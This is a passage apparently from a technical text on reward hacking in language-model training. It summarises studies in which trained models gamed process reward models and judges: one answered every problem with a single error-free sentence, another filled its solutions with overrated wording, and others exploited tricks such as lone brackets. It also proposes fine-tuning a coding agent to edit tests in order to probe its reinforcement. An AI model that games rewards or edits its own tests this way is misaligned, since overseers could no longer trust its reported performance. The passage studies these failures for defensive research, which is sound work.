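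*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on two families of process reward models for mathematics. Skywork's models estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, so the researchers used the last step's score. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first error, so they used the lowest step score.

They began with static tests on the 7-billion-parameter version of each, editing existing solutions and recording the average change in score.

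| Edit | Change in Qwen's score | Change in Skywork's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rephrasing, reordering within a step, adding or removing words | −0.01 to −0.03 | −0.02 to −0.04 |
| Changing the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Adding a false assumption to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swapping in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Removing the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes of style barely moved either model's scores, and both models missed some serious faults. According to the paper's text, Skywork is better than Qwen at detecting a swapped question, but these averages contradict that, so the ranking on that edit is uncertain. In a separate test, an automated search using the models' gradients found text that greatly inflated the smaller Skywork model's scores for flawed solutions, but the search was much less successful with the other two models.

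The researchers then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. The process reward model's score was the only reward. The paper summarizes the results as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but its description of the Skywork run gives a reward above 0.8.

With Qwen's reward model, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no error, so a reward model that looks for errors does not penalize it.

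With Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter model, the language model wrote elaborate but mostly wrong solutions. To find out how much of its gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had its solutions to the 2025 problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after it, and 0.472 once the trained model's solutions had new wording. Style therefore accounted for

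$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%$$

of the gain. The other 57% isn't necessarily better mathematics. It covers everything that rephrasing preserves, including false steps that happen to score well. The comparison also lacks rephrased solutions from before training, which would have shown how much rewording alone costs.

Rephrasing had caused a drop of only 0.02 in the static test. The two results aren't strictly comparable because they come from Skywork models of different sizes. But a likely reason for the difference is that training fills solutions with wording that the model overrates and that ordinary solutions rarely contain. A test on pairs of steps from before training can't detect this change.

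These failures belong in the first row of the table of explanations. An answer check would have given almost all of these solutions no reward, so the reward models had misjudged them, and new labels would correct the scores. Tiwari and colleagues didn't measure inherited value, because they had no version of either model trained on audited labels. Flawed solutions with right answers in the training data might have contributed to the high scores, but so might many other things. The competition problems were also very hard for such a small model, which left little legitimate success to reinforce.

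Developers can track the gap between reward and true performance during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading the same answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. A fixed bias in either judge shifts its whole curve up or down, so a growing gap is the sign of hacking. For a foresight model, developers can track the gap between label reward and audit results.

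### Why a clean run can mean little

An agent can't learn an exploit that it almost never tries. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) measured this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* with language models that judge mathematics answers. Some of these judges accept a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. The researchers first fine-tuned a small model to produce 14 such tricks, each in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of its training examples, and then trained it against each judge.

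They predicted the first trick the model would exploit from its exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers per training step, $\hat p$ is how often the model tries the trick beforehand, and FPR is how often the judge accepts it. Exploitation became established in 12 of the main runs. The first trick had the highest exposure in all 12 but the highest FPR in only 6.

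Three control runs also used the most vulnerable judge, but without planted tricks. All three matching runs with planted tricks ended in exploitation, while the controls showed none over 300 steps. The judge was equally easy to fool in both cases. The original model had produced such tricks in 19 of 174,760 answers. At that rate, a 300-step run with 256 answers per step would contain about eight, whereas each trick that took hold had first appeared in at least 234 rewarded answers.

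The length of the run and the difficulty of the problems can also change the result. In the experiments by Wang, Hao and colleagues, hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, so a test that stopped at step 300 would have missed three of the six runs that hacked. In two more settings, the planted flaw never had any visible effect. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, where few honest answers earned a reward and so an accepted trick had about 2.6 times as much influence on training.

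The same doubt applies to Heath's learned approval, which showed no hacking after a very short run. Developers who report a run without hacking should also report how often the agent took the setup action. If it never did so in 1,000 independent episodes, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, and the agent would then take the action about 3,000 times in a million episodes of full training.

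A better test starts with an agent that already takes the setup action, as in the Camera Dropbox trials that began with a policy that always blocked the camera. Developers could fine-tune the coding agent to edit tests in about 4% of episodes, then train copies of it against $f_R$ and $f_A$. If test edits become more common under $f_R$ and rarer under $f_A$, the foresight model is reinforcing the setup. If they become rarer under both, that is some evidence that the model does not reinforce it, because the agent tried the step many times. This test works only for setup actions that the developers can name. For others, they have to rely on long runs with capable agents on hard tasks, and on audits of the steps those agents start to take more often.
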